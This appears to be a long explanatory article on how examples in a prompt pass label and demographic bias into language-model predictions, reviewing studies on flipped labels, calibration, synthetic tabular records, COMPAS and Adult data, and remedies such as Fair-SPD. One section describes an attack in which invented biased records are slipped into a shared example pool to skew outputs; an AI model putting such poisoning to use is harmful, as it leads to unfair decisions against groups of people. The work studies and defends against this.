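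An early reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), argued that the insensitivity to labels did not hold consistently across settings. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, then repeated the random-label test on nine tasks with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, and recorded the probability that each model gave to the right answer. When a model performed better than chance with correct labels, random labels almost always made it worse. The largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, got worse on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the earlier test missed this: it measured only final answers, it stopped at 16 examples, only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and performance on some tasks may have been close to chance. The first reason matters in practice because a model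 can give the same answer with less confidence. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities would then charge different rates, even though a test of yes-or-no decisions found no change.

### Instruction tuning and unfamiliar tasks

In the 2023 experiments, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to protect models against labels that contradict a familiar meaning and to help them learn meaningless ones. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, relied more on what the label words normally mean and never fell below chance. When Wei and colleagues replaced those words with "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned models learned from the examples better than the originals did.

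Task familiarity matters for the same reason. Pretraining gives a model a strong prior about whether "subpar acting" is praise, but none about which of two researchers wrote a private message to the other. Kossen and colleagues built the second task from their own correspondence, and LLaMa-2 models learned to identify the writer from the examples alone. On familiar tasks with altered labels, performance levelled off before the models had fully adopted the new rule, and extra instructions helped only partly. When the rule changed midway through the prompt, the later examples influenced predictions more than the earlier ones.

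A loan decision probably falls in between. "Approved" is a familiar word, but it is much harder to tell whether someone who earns 3,400 a month will repay 8,000 over two years than whether a film review is positive. Small models tend to keep labelling film reviews correctly when the labels in their examples are flipped, but this result may therefore overstate how well they would avoid copying the bias in a lender's records.

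### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that models weigh labels against a prior, but not the idea that models below a fixed size ignore reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correct labels and 47.4% with eight reversed ones, so slightly more than half of its answers followed the reversed labels. On detecting duplicate questions, it scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with correct labels and 71.6% with reversed ones, so examples helped even with wrong labels, as in the 2022 tests.

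Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. Accuracy is more informative, and it was still falling when the test stopped. On the review tasks, one reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

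Other experiments suggest that more examples would have continued the trend. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotions, labels with their ordinary meaning worked best below 16 examples. With more examples, reversed labels caught up or did slightly better in one setting. In another setting, meaningful labels stayed well ahead of meaningless ones however many examples there were. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, including some that replace attention with other mechanisms, could learn reversed labels on some tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to reverse its labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Predictions from a formula for belief updating had a correlation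 of 0.96 with the model's behaviour.

The most useful recent test for anyone who writes rules for a model is in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two instruction-tuned models political texts to classify, with 8 to 20 similar texts as examples. Then they swapped two labels in the examples and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of predictions of either label that switched to the other. In the columns marked "with definitions", the prompt also included written definitions of the categories with their original meanings.

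| Swapped labels | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with definitions | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for welfare / for the environment | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| Protest / rally | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Assassination / terrorism | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

The larger model followed the swapped examples more often when they were its only guidance, as in 2023. Unlike Flan-PaLM, it did so despite its instruction tuning, perhaps because the swapped labels are close in meaning and the examples resembled the new text. Written definitions helped a lot for two of the pairs and little for the third. A fair lending policy added to a prompt full of unfair decisions may therefore fail to override them. The prompts with definitions also differed in other ways, such as their list of available labels, so the definitions may not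 account for all of the improvement.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the language models with a simple vote, which gives a new text the most common label among the same retrieved examples. On the two tasks where examples helped most, the vote achieved 74–93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from the examples. A lender who prompts a model with the past applicants most similar to each new applicant would probably get something close to the majority decision on those past applicants.

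Majority-label bias and the greater influence of examples on larger models are the early findings that have held up best. The claim that random labels barely matter, which Liu cites with approval, has not held up. In a four-way version of the animal test, random labels reduced accuracy from 78–92% to 45–73%. It is much less clear how the strongest models of late 2026 treat contradictory labels, because Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and most of the other models in these tests are far smaller.

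### Correct labels can mislead too

A support set has group bias when a feature of the applicants is linked to the label. Among the ordinary text experiments, those on length most closely resemble this. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose 16 correctly labelled examples so that one class contained only very long texts and the other only very short ones. The five models they tested, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, did worse on texts that didn't fit this pattern, such as short texts from the class whose examples were all long.

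The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and grew as Schoch and Ji added more, as the Bayesian account predicts. It showed no steady trend with model size. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Schoch and Ji also fine-tuned Llama 3 on texts with a length bias, then used the effect to counteract that bias without further training by putting examples with the opposite pattern in the prompt.

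This effect can occur even when every label is accurate. If a lender happened to pick creditworthy applicants from group A and uncreditworthy ones from group B, the model could learn to use group as a shortcut. The length of a loan file could also be a proxy for group, for example if recent immigrants have shorter credit histories and therefore shorter records.

The subject matter of the examples can shift predictions even when it has no link to the labels. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-J to sort news articles into world, sports, business and technology. They built four sets of examples, each with articles that all leaned towards one topic. The labels and their order were the same in every set, so an audit that only counts labels would find no difference between them. The test articles were evenly split, so an unbiased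 model should have given each label about 25% on average. GPT-J gave "business" 34% with business-flavoured examples and 25–28% with the other sets. It gave "technology" 28% with technology-flavoured examples and 18–21% with the others. Jang and colleagues call this the demonstration shortcut, meaning that the model responds to what the example texts are about instead of learning how texts and labels go together.

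### How calibration works, and why it leaves the gap

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, in which the user runs the prompt with "N/A" in place of the new case. An empty review should score 50% positive, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8% with one of their prompts. The excess estimates the combined bias from the prompt and pretraining. The user then divides the model's probability for each label by that label's probability for "N/A", and picks the label with the larger result. For a review that scores 58% positive, this gives $0.58/0.618 = 0.94$ for positive and $0.42/0.382 = 1.10$ for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, the procedure is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive", here from 50% to 61.8%. Contextual calibration improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

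Later tests of contextual calibration were less favourable. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias in ten models on 279 tasks, using several sets of examples for each. One of their measures is the spread of a model's accuracy across labels, divided by its overall accuracy. For Llama-2 it was 0.6 or more with at most two examples and about 0.4 with eight, and further examples hardly reduced it. Contextual calibration brought little or no improvement on average and made the bias of instruction-tuned versions substantially worse. Their own method, which worked better, replaces "N/A" with the examples themselves. The model predicts each example's label from the other examples, and its average preference for each label serves as the estimate of its bias. Jang and colleagues do something similar, but also repeat the predictions with each example's words in random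 order to capture associations with single words. Their method raised GPT-J's average F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.48 to 0.60 across 27 datasets.

All these methods estimate the preference from the prompt, so the correction is the same for every applicant. If the model gives an applicant a probability $p$ of approval and an empty application a probability $c$, the corrected odds are

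$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

With 80 examples per group, the Bayesian model of the invented lender predicted approval rates of 58% for group A and 26% for group B, so the odds of approval are 3.9 times as high for A. Calibration multiplies both groups' odds by the same number, so this ratio stays the same. If an empty application scores 42%, calibration raises the probabilities to 66% and 33%, and the gap grows from 32 points to 33.

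Calibration may not detect bias between groups. For example, a prompt might contain four applicants from each group, with officers approving three from A and one from B. Approvals and refusals are equally common, so an empty application could well score 50%, and calibration would then change nothing. The measure used by Reif and Schwartz would not reveal the bias either, because a model that copies the officers is equally accurate on approvals and refusals when the officers' decisions are treated as the correct answers.

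Moving the threshold can still change the gap in final decisions, since it changes which applicants are approved. A threshold low enough to approve everybody would close the gap. But nothing in the method makes the gap more likely to shrink than to grow. A lender could instead estimate a separate correction for each group, using an otherwise empty application that states the group. This would remove accurate differences between the groups along with the unfair ones, and it would not correct for differences that the model infers from a postcode.

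## Experiments that put a measured amount of demographic bias into the examples

The tests with altered labels mostly used texts that don't identify anyone's sex or race. Recasens and colleagues ran a similar test on records of people, in a study of synthetic data first posted in June 2025 and revised since. They chose how much bias to put into the examples, gave the examples to language models and measured how much of the bias reappeared. The models wrote records of imaginary people, which the researchers then used to train ordinary classifiers. An organization might do this if it has fewer than a hundred real records, too few to train a good classifier.

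### How the experiment works

The study used four open models with 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Granite-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. Each prompt contained 20 to 100 example records and usually asked for two new ones. The researchers drew fresh examples after every ten prompts, so the 5,000 synthetic records for each setting came from about 250 sets of examples.

Most of the results concern two datasets. Adult contains US census records, labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains US criminal-justice records, labelled by whether the person reoffended within two years. The study also used two medical datasets, on diabetes and thyroid disease.

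Recasens and colleagues started from their reference prompt, made of the model's own zero-shot output, and changed only the column they wanted to study. Adding more Black people from a real dataset would also have changed other things, such as the mix of occupations. The records that the model writes from the unchanged prompt form the reference distribution.

Their mixture formula is, in full,

$$D_G \approx (1-\alpha_k)\,\tilde{D}_0 + \alpha_k\,\Phi_M(D_P).$$

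$D_G$ is the distribution of the generated records, $\tilde{D}_0$ is the distribution of the records the model writes without examples, and $D_P$ is the distribution of the examples in the prompt. $\Phi_M$ is the transformation that model $M$ applies to $D_P$, and $\alpha_k$ is the influence of $k$ examples. Since $\Phi_M$ can be any transformation, the equation alone rules out very little. It becomes testable if we assume that $\Phi_M$ leaves each group's share of the examples unchanged. If a group makes up a share $m$ of the records the model writes without examples and a share $p$ of the examples, its share of the output should then be $(1-\alpha_k)m + \alpha_k p$. Plotted against $p$, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha_k$.

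### Group shares, outcomes and intersections

The first experiments changed only how many of the examples described people from a particular group, such as Black people or women. In all four models, the group's share of the synthetic records rose linearly with its share of the examples, so representation bias in the prompt carried over to the output.

Next, the researchers changed the link between group and outcome by varying the share of women with high incomes in the Adult examples while keeping the men's share at half. The prompt asked for one record from each group, so the bias could affect only the outcomes, not the number of men and women. In every model's output, the women's high-income rate moved with the rate in the examples. The men's rate hardly moved in Qwen-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, but it shifted noticeably in Mistral-7B. The bias in Mistral-7B was therefore less specific to women,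 but not necessarily smaller. A Bayesian learner would also shift the men's rate if it gave some weight to the possibility that both groups have the same rate.

The third set of experiments used the four combinations of sex and race, and the models copied patterns across these combinations too. An audit that checks sex and race separately can miss such patterns. Suppose that Black women and White men in the examples mostly have high incomes, while Black men and White women mostly have low ones. If each combination has the same number of examples, women as a whole can earn as much as men, and Black people as much as White people.

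The main prompts told the model to mirror the distributions of features and labels in the examples, which could explain why it reproduced their bias. When Recasens and colleagues later removed this instruction, the bias still passed into the synthetic records. They tested this only with Mistral-7B and Granite-8B on COMPAS, but given the result, the instruction probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

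### Estimating the propagation slope

To measure the copying, the researchers calculated drift, which is how far a set of records differs from the reference distribution. For a categorical column, drift is half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share. If the reference is 50% Black and 50% White and the prompt is 80% Black and 20% White, the drift in that column is $(0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3$. They averaged drift over all the categorical columns, calculated a comparable average for the numerical columns, and added the two. They then plotted the drift of the output against the drift of the prompt and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares.

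Suppose a group makes up 20%, 50% and 80% of the examples in three prompts, and 26%, 50% and 74% of the corresponding outputs. Its share of the outputs rises 48 points while its share of the examples rises 60, so the slope is 0.8. The slope would be 1 if the outputs matched the proportions in the examples exactly, and 0 if those proportions had no effect.

The slope rises with the number of examples. In all four models, the shares in the output moved closer to those in the prompt as the number of examples increased from 20 to 80. The Bayesian calculation predicts this if the prior is worth a fixed number of examples. Adding examples to make the synthetic data more realistic therefore also makes the model copy the examples' bias more closely.

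Drift was less regular than group shares. It was smaller for sex than for race with Mixtral-8x7B, and noisy for sex with the two smallest models. The relationship for race was not quite linear with Qwen-70B. Drift combines every column in the record, so a change in one column can also affect drift through other columns that the model associates with sex or race.

### From synthetic records to a classifier

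In the remaining experiments, the researchers started with 80 real records as examples and replaced 0%, 30% or 60% of them with invented ones that linked a chosen group to a chosen outcome. This imitates an attack by someone who contributes to a shared pool of examples. Each invented record looked plausible on its own. The researchers then trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, on the synthetic records and tested it on real people.

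The table shows the results for COMPAS, where the invented records linked African-American people to reoffending. Gaps are statistical parity differences, and more negative numbers mean worse outcomes for African-American people. F1 is the average over the two classes, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model that wrote the records | Share of biased examples | Gap in synthetic records | Gap in predictions for real people | F1 |
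|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | −0.19 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| | 30% | −0.38 | −0.27 | 0.49 |
| | 60% | −0.43 | −0.35 | 0.55 |
| Granite-8B | 0% | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| | 30% | −0.25 | −0.32 | 0.56 |
| | 60% | −0.33 | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.54 |
| | 30% | −0.25 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| | 60% | −0.41 | −0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0% | −0.51 | −0.34 | 0.56 |
| | 30% | −0.72 | −0.43 | 0.56 |
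| | 60% | −0.85 | −0.57 | 0.56 |

With records from Mistral-7B, the classifier's gap grew from 5 to 35 percentage points while F1 stayed nearly level. Recasens and colleagues conclude that an organization that checks only accuracy would not notice the bias. COMPAS is a weak example because an F1 of 0.52 has little room to fall. Adult is a better example. With records from Granite-8B, F1 was 0.74 without biased examples and 0.75 when 60% of the examples were biased, while the gap grew from 10 to 28 points.

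Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of biased examples widened the gap in the synthetic COMPAS records by about 3 points for Granite-8B, 4 for Mistral-7B, 4.5 for Mixtral-8x7B and almost 6 for Qwen-70B. Qwen-70B also had by far the largest gap before anyone added biased examples. A random forest trained on real records had a gap of 13 points, but the records that Qwen-70B wrote from 80 real examples had a gap of 51. Most of that gap seems to come from the model's existing associations with race and crime.

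The gap can shrink as the examples become more biased, so an audit that measures only the gap can miss the most heavily biased prompt. In the first version of the study, which used some different models, Llama-70B's gap on COMPAS was 69 points with no biased examples, almost 100 with 40% biased, and 2 with all of them biased. In that last case, the model gave both groups the unfavourable label almost every time, presumably because the examples contained no other label.

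Removing race from the classifier's inputs reduced its disparity on COMPAS, but the disparity still rose slightly as the share of biased examples grew. The classifier was probably using other features as proxies for race, since they were linked to race in the invented records.

Label bias is also a serious problem for classifiers trained without a language model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) increased label bias in steps, mainly for logistic regression, and found that it affected fairness much more than underrepresentation did. Even when label bias was weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely could be better than including it.

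Synthetic training data can also pass bias to a language model. Li, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real biographies mixed with biased ones the model had generated (*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They varied the biased share from 5% to 50% and asked the model to identify people's professions. At every share, its accuracy rose for men and fell for women. When they repeated the process over several rounds, the bias grew and eventually harmed results for the majority group too.

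### Where the results are inconsistent

The bias appeared more reliably in the synthetic records than in the classifier. On Adult, raising the share of biased examples from 30% to 60% slightly increased the gap in Mixtral-8x7B's records, but the classifier's gap shrank from 20 to 14 points. On bank marketing data, where the target group was customers under 30, the gap in the synthetic records clearly grew for both models tested. The classifier's gap grew a little with Granite-8B and hardly at all with Mixtral-8x7B.

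The diabetes data show why the sign of a gap matters. The biased examples linked the target group, people aged 21 to 30, to diabetes. Young people have less diabetes in reality, so the gap started out positive and the false examples made it smaller. When the classifier was trained on records from Mistral-7B, its gap fell from 0.19 to 0.09, compared with 0.29 for a classifier trained on real data. A gap of zero is usually considered best, so by that measure the classifier trained on corrupted data would count as fairer.

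Another comparison varied the type of classifier while still using Granite-8B to generate the COMPAS records. The gap grew from −0.43 to −0.53 for logistic regression, from −0.34 to −0.38 for gradient boosting and from −0.15 to −0.25 for TabPFN, which is also an in-context learner. It shrank from −0.52 to −0.41 for the random forest, although Recasens and colleagues write that disparity increased for all four classifiers.

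The random forest figures also conflict with the main results. With no biased examples, the same combination of model, classifier and data has a gap of −0.12 in one table and −0.52 in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Biased examples widened this gap by 17 points according to one table and narrowed it by 11 according to the other. Until someone resolves this, the Granite-8B results on COMPAS are poor evidence about the size of the effect on classifiers. The results for the other three models are more useful, and all show an effect in the same direction.

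The confidence intervals for the synthetic records are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the records were independent, but about 20 records share each set of examples. Some intervals are still wide. For Mixtral-8x7B on Adult, 30% biased examples moved the gap by −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.00.

### An outlier filter and five remedies

An organization could try to find the biased examples before using them. Recasens and colleagues tested an outlier filter, which looks for records that differ from the rest. It detected the manipulation in some settings but also removed about half of the clean examples. If 24 of 80 examples were biased, that would leave about 28 of the 56 clean ones. Comparing the synthetic records with a large set of real ones would reveal the distortion, but an organization that had such a set wouldn't need synthetic data.

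They also tested five remedies that change only the prompt:

- A random subset of the examples, which serves mainly as a control.
- A subset with equal numbers from each group.
- Fair-SPD, which repeatedly removes whichever example brings the gap in outcomes closest to zero, and stops when the gap is within 2 percentage points.
- Correlation filtering, which removes the examples whose features are most closely tied to the sensitive attribute.
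- An instruction to the model to treat the groups fairly.

The first two kept the same number of examples as Fair-SPD to make the comparison fair. The table shows the classifier's gap when 30% of the original 80 examples were biased.

| Remedy | Granite-8B, Adult | Mixtral-8x7B, Adult | Qwen-70B, Adult | Granite-8B, COMPAS | Mixtral-8x7B, COMPAS | Qwen-70B, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
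| Random subset | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| Equal group numbers | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| Fair-SPD | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.36 |
| Correlation filtering | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Fairness instruction | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.05 |

Fair-SPD was the most consistent remedy and reduced the gap in all six cases. But on COMPAS, a random subset of the same size achieved more than half of Fair-SPD's improvement. A random subset has about the same proportion of biased examples as the full set, so it should help only by making the prompt shorter. With Granite-8B, the random subset halved the classifier's gap without reducing the gap in the synthetic records, which suggests that much of the change was chance. The gap with Fair-SPD was 3 to 6 points smaller than with the random subset in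 five cases and 12 points smaller in the sixth.

In that sixth case, Qwen-70B on Adult, the parity gap almost disappeared, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.09 to 0.36. The classifier had become much worse at recognizing high earners in one group than in the other.

The largest improvement in the table is also misleading. With the fairness instruction, Qwen-70B's gap on COMPAS fell from 43 points to 5, but its F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.39, well below what guessing would get. The classifier probably gave nearly everyone the same answer, like the dummy models in the loan tests. The instruction worked better for Granite-8B, where it reduced the gap on both datasets and lowered F1 by at most 2 points. On Adult, it widened the gap for the other two models.

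Correlation filtering had little effect in half of the cases. An earlier version of the study also tested it with Mistral-7B on COMPAS, where the gap grew from 27 to 38 points.

### Later tests of direct prediction

Copying a pattern into synthetic records is a different task from judging a person. An experimenter would measure how bias carries over into direct predictions by raising the bias in the examples step by step and asking the model for decisions at each step. Experiments on medical tasks that vary the share of positive cases within each patient group come closest to this design, and other recent experiments include only part of it.

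*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested language models on the Adult income dataset with and without examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did no better than chance and showed negligible racial gaps. When examples were added, accuracy improved and gaps appeared in every model. But real incomes in Adult differ by race, so any model that learns to predict them will tend to show a gap, whether or not the examples are biased. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) controlled the shares of groups and labels in the prompt, but two of its three mixes included nobody from the privileged group, so they contained no gap between groups for a model to copy.

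A test without demographic groups casts doubt on whether bias in direct judgments rises linearly with bias in the examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a language model judged whether answers to questions were acceptable. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised its acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above that of human judges, but an equally strong skew towards rejection left it within 1.5 points of the human rate. The share of accepted examples correlated with the acceptance rate at 0.76 on one dataset and 0.79 on the other, but this came from a single jump rather than a steady trend. If loan decisions worked this way, a group with mostly approvals in the examples would gain an advantage, while a group with mostly refusals might not be penalized.

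In other decisions, refusals in the examples do have a strong effect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a written policy, a request for something like a refund, and three similar past cases. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Changing the three past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points across nine policies adapted from real ones. The effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and, on fictional policies, 31 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models followed past decisions even though they had instructions to apply the written rules.

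The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without any recorded decisions, cases that deserved approval made DeepSeek approve the new request 26 points less often than cases that deserved denial. The new request may simply look weaker beside strong ones. This makes one combination especially harmful:

| What the three past cases deserved | Approval rate when recorded as denied | Approval rate with no decision shown | Approval rate when recorded as approved |
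|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

With no past cases as examples, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests. When the past cases deserved approval but were recorded as denied, it approved 5.6%. A lender's biased files contain cases like these, in which officers refused creditworthy members of group B. The requests in this test had no sensitive attribute, so the test can't show that a model would treat group B this way, but it does show that using unfair refusals as examples can sharply reduce approvals.

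The effect depends heavily on how similar the past cases are to the new request. In the table, the past cases were near-copies of the new request. When Yao and colleagues instead used variants of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points. Changing them made no difference for requests that DeepSeek always denied without past cases.

Systems that search a database for the most similar past cases tend to find near-copies if there are any. Yao and colleagues built such a database and reversed a quarter of its decisions. When they chose the decisions at random, DeepSeek's answers moved about 18 points toward the errors. When they reversed the decisions in the cases that the search ranked highest, the answers moved 40 points. An officer's bias against one group could resemble the second experiment for members of that group, because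 a search for similar applicants will often return people from the same group.

As a remedy, the researchers had a model decide each past case again from its facts and showed the new decision in place of the recorded one. This reduced the movement to less than 10 points, both for random errors and for errors in the highest-ranked cases, but it missed their preset target, and the checking model's own mistakes also affected the answers. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well against random errors, leaving a movement of 3 points, but left 17 points when the errors were in the highest-ranked cases. Neither method requires knowing which decisions are wrong, but a checking model that is biased against group B will put that bias into the examples.

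## Language models on income, credit and court records

When a language model classifies people from rows of data, adding examples to the prompt can widen or narrow the gap between groups in its predictions. Which happens seems to depend mainly on whether the gap in the examples is larger or smaller than the gap in its predictions without them. Most experiments use the same three public datasets, and flaws in those datasets limit what we can learn.

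### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) surveyed fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

Adult's 48,842 records come from a US census survey of March 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated that about 24% of the population earned more than the dataset's threshold of $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model that predicts a low income for every woman will therefore be right about most of them. A standard logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall. A different threshold would change the size of the gaps between groups. Equal opportunity gaps are also uncertain because some groups have so few high earners. The labels are reported earnings, so they reflect inequality in incomes rather than anyone's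 biased decisions.

The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-assessment tool of the same name scored in 2013 and 2014. Its labels record new arrests rather than new crimes, so they have measurement bias. A model with equal true positive rates across groups on these labels may still treat those groups unequally when judged by actual crimes.

German Credit contains 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It includes only people who received a loan, and bad loans are deliberately overrepresented. Its worst flaw for fairness research is that the popular version uses one code for both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. Many researchers try to infer it anyway. The 13-point approval gap that Azime and colleagues found for FinMA-7B-full on this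 dataset is therefore not a reliable comparison of men and women.

### Examples narrowed GPT-3.5's gap

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, tested GPT-3.5 on records from the Adult dataset with no examples, with 50 random examples, and with 50 examples whose labels they flipped. True positives here are people the model correctly identified as high earners.

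| Examples in the prompt | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.840 | 0.483 | 90% / 74% |
| 50 with correct labels | 0.429 | 0.700 | 0.271 | 90% / 78% |
| 50 with flipped labels | 0.800 | 0.763 | 0.037 | 68% / 61% |

Correct examples cut the gap by 21 points, but 14 of those points came from the model missing more high-earning men. Flipped labels almost closed the gap but made the model much less accurate. Most people in the Adult dataset earn less than $50,000, so flipping the labels marks most of the examples as high earners. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for about 40% of women with flipped labels, up from 8% with correct ones. Only about 13% of the women actually had a high income. The model also predicted high incomes for many more men.

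Liu and colleagues take the effect of flipping as further evidence that GPT-3.5 has a bias from pretraining, reasoning that reversed examples can only cancel a bias that was already there. But a general shift towards predicting high incomes would also have raised women's true positive rate. The gap without any examples is better evidence. That gap fell from 48 points to 27 when the researchers removed sex from the records. The rest could come from proxies, such as a column that lists people as "husband" or "wife".

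On COMPAS, correct examples reduced the equal opportunity gap between African-American defendants and others from 33 points to 21. Among people labeled as not reoffending, the share whom GPT-3.5 classified correctly fell for both groups, from 56% to 50% for African-Americans and from 89% to 71% for everyone else. The records also included the COMPAS tool's own risk rating, which may account for some of the gap. Liu and colleagues' table shows a parity gap of 25 points for GPT-3.5 with examples, 27 for a random forest and 28 for a small neural network, although they write that the remaining disparity was larger than that of conventional models.

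They also write that flipping labels reduced bias on all three datasets. On German Credit, however, the equal opportunity gap grew from 0.3 percentage points with correct labels to 17 with flipped ones. The reported rates are consistent with a test set that has only 19 creditworthy borrowers coded as women, in which case 17 points would be about three people.

### Examples gave small models a gap

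*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* reports the opposite effect. The paper mainly studies a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single text. It compares VaultGemma-1B, which Google trained this way, with two ordinary models, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-2B. None of the three had instruction tuning.

On Adult, both ordinary models were exactly 50% accurate without examples and showed no racial parity gap. With four random examples, their accuracy rose to about 56% and gaps of 5 and 6 points appeared. With eight, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy reached 57% and its gap 7 points, while Gemma-3-1B fell back to 52% and 1 point. Random examples lowered VaultGemma's accuracy from 54% to 49% and its gap from 4 points to 2, although the paper describes the increase in bias as consistent across all models.

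These effects are small. The test set had 500 people of each race, so the standard error of a single measured gap could be as large as 3 points. The test set was also balanced, with equal numbers of high and low earners in each group, which tends to make gaps look smaller. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* found that, without examples, GPT-4o-mini's parity gap between men and women on Adult was 14 points on a balanced test set and 26 on one with the natural mix of people.

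### How both results can be true

The mixture formula that Recasens and colleagues used for synthetic records can explain both results. Let $G_0$ be a model's parity gap without examples, $G_E$ the gap in the examples and $\alpha$ the weight of the examples. The gap in the predictions is then roughly

$$G = (1-\alpha)\,G_0 + \alpha\,G_E.$$

If both gaps favour the same group, examples narrow the gap when $G_E$ is smaller than $G_0$ and widen it when $G_E$ is larger.

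GPT-3.5 had a parity gap of 40 points on Adult without examples. The published figures imply that about 30% of the men and 13% of the women in the test data were high earners, so random examples would have an average gap of about 17 points. GPT-3.5's gap with examples was 26 points, which matches the formula if $\alpha$ is about 0.6. GPT-3.5 exaggerated a real difference, and the examples moved its predictions closer to the facts. The share of men it classified as high earners fell from 46% to 34%, while the share of women rose from 6.5% to 8%. Majority-label bias can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered both shares.

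The two ordinary Gemma models started with a gap of zero because they couldn't do the task. Their only information about who earned more came from the examples, so the examples produced both the accuracy and the gap.

We can check the formula on other tasks because *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* tested GPT-4o-mini with no examples and with 16 random ones. We can approximate $G_E$ with the gap of conventional models trained on all the data without bias correction. The Credit task appears to use the dataset of 30,000 card customers that *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) traces to a wave of defaults in Taiwan. It is a different dataset from German Credit. The table gives parity gaps in percentage points.

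| Task | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o-mini, 16 examples | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 26.2 | 14.5 | 18.1 |
| Adult, race | 21.3 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| COMPAS, sex | 23.6 | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 60.8 | 39.3 | 28.7 |
| Credit, sex | 8.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Credit, age | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5.3 |

The formula predicts the right direction in five of the six tasks. The exception is COMPAS by sex, where the gap did not grow as predicted. Equal opportunity gaps moved in the predicted direction in all six. In three tasks the parity gap went past that of the conventional models, perhaps because a sample of 16 people can have a much larger or smaller gap than the full dataset. Six tasks from three datasets are a weak test, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

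Results for four stronger models on Adult also support the explanation. Without examples, the racial parity gap was 15 points for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, 16 for GPT-5, 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek-v3.2. With 16 random examples, all four had gaps between 12 and 14 points, even though they began with quite different priors.

### Loans in Ghana, Germany and the United States

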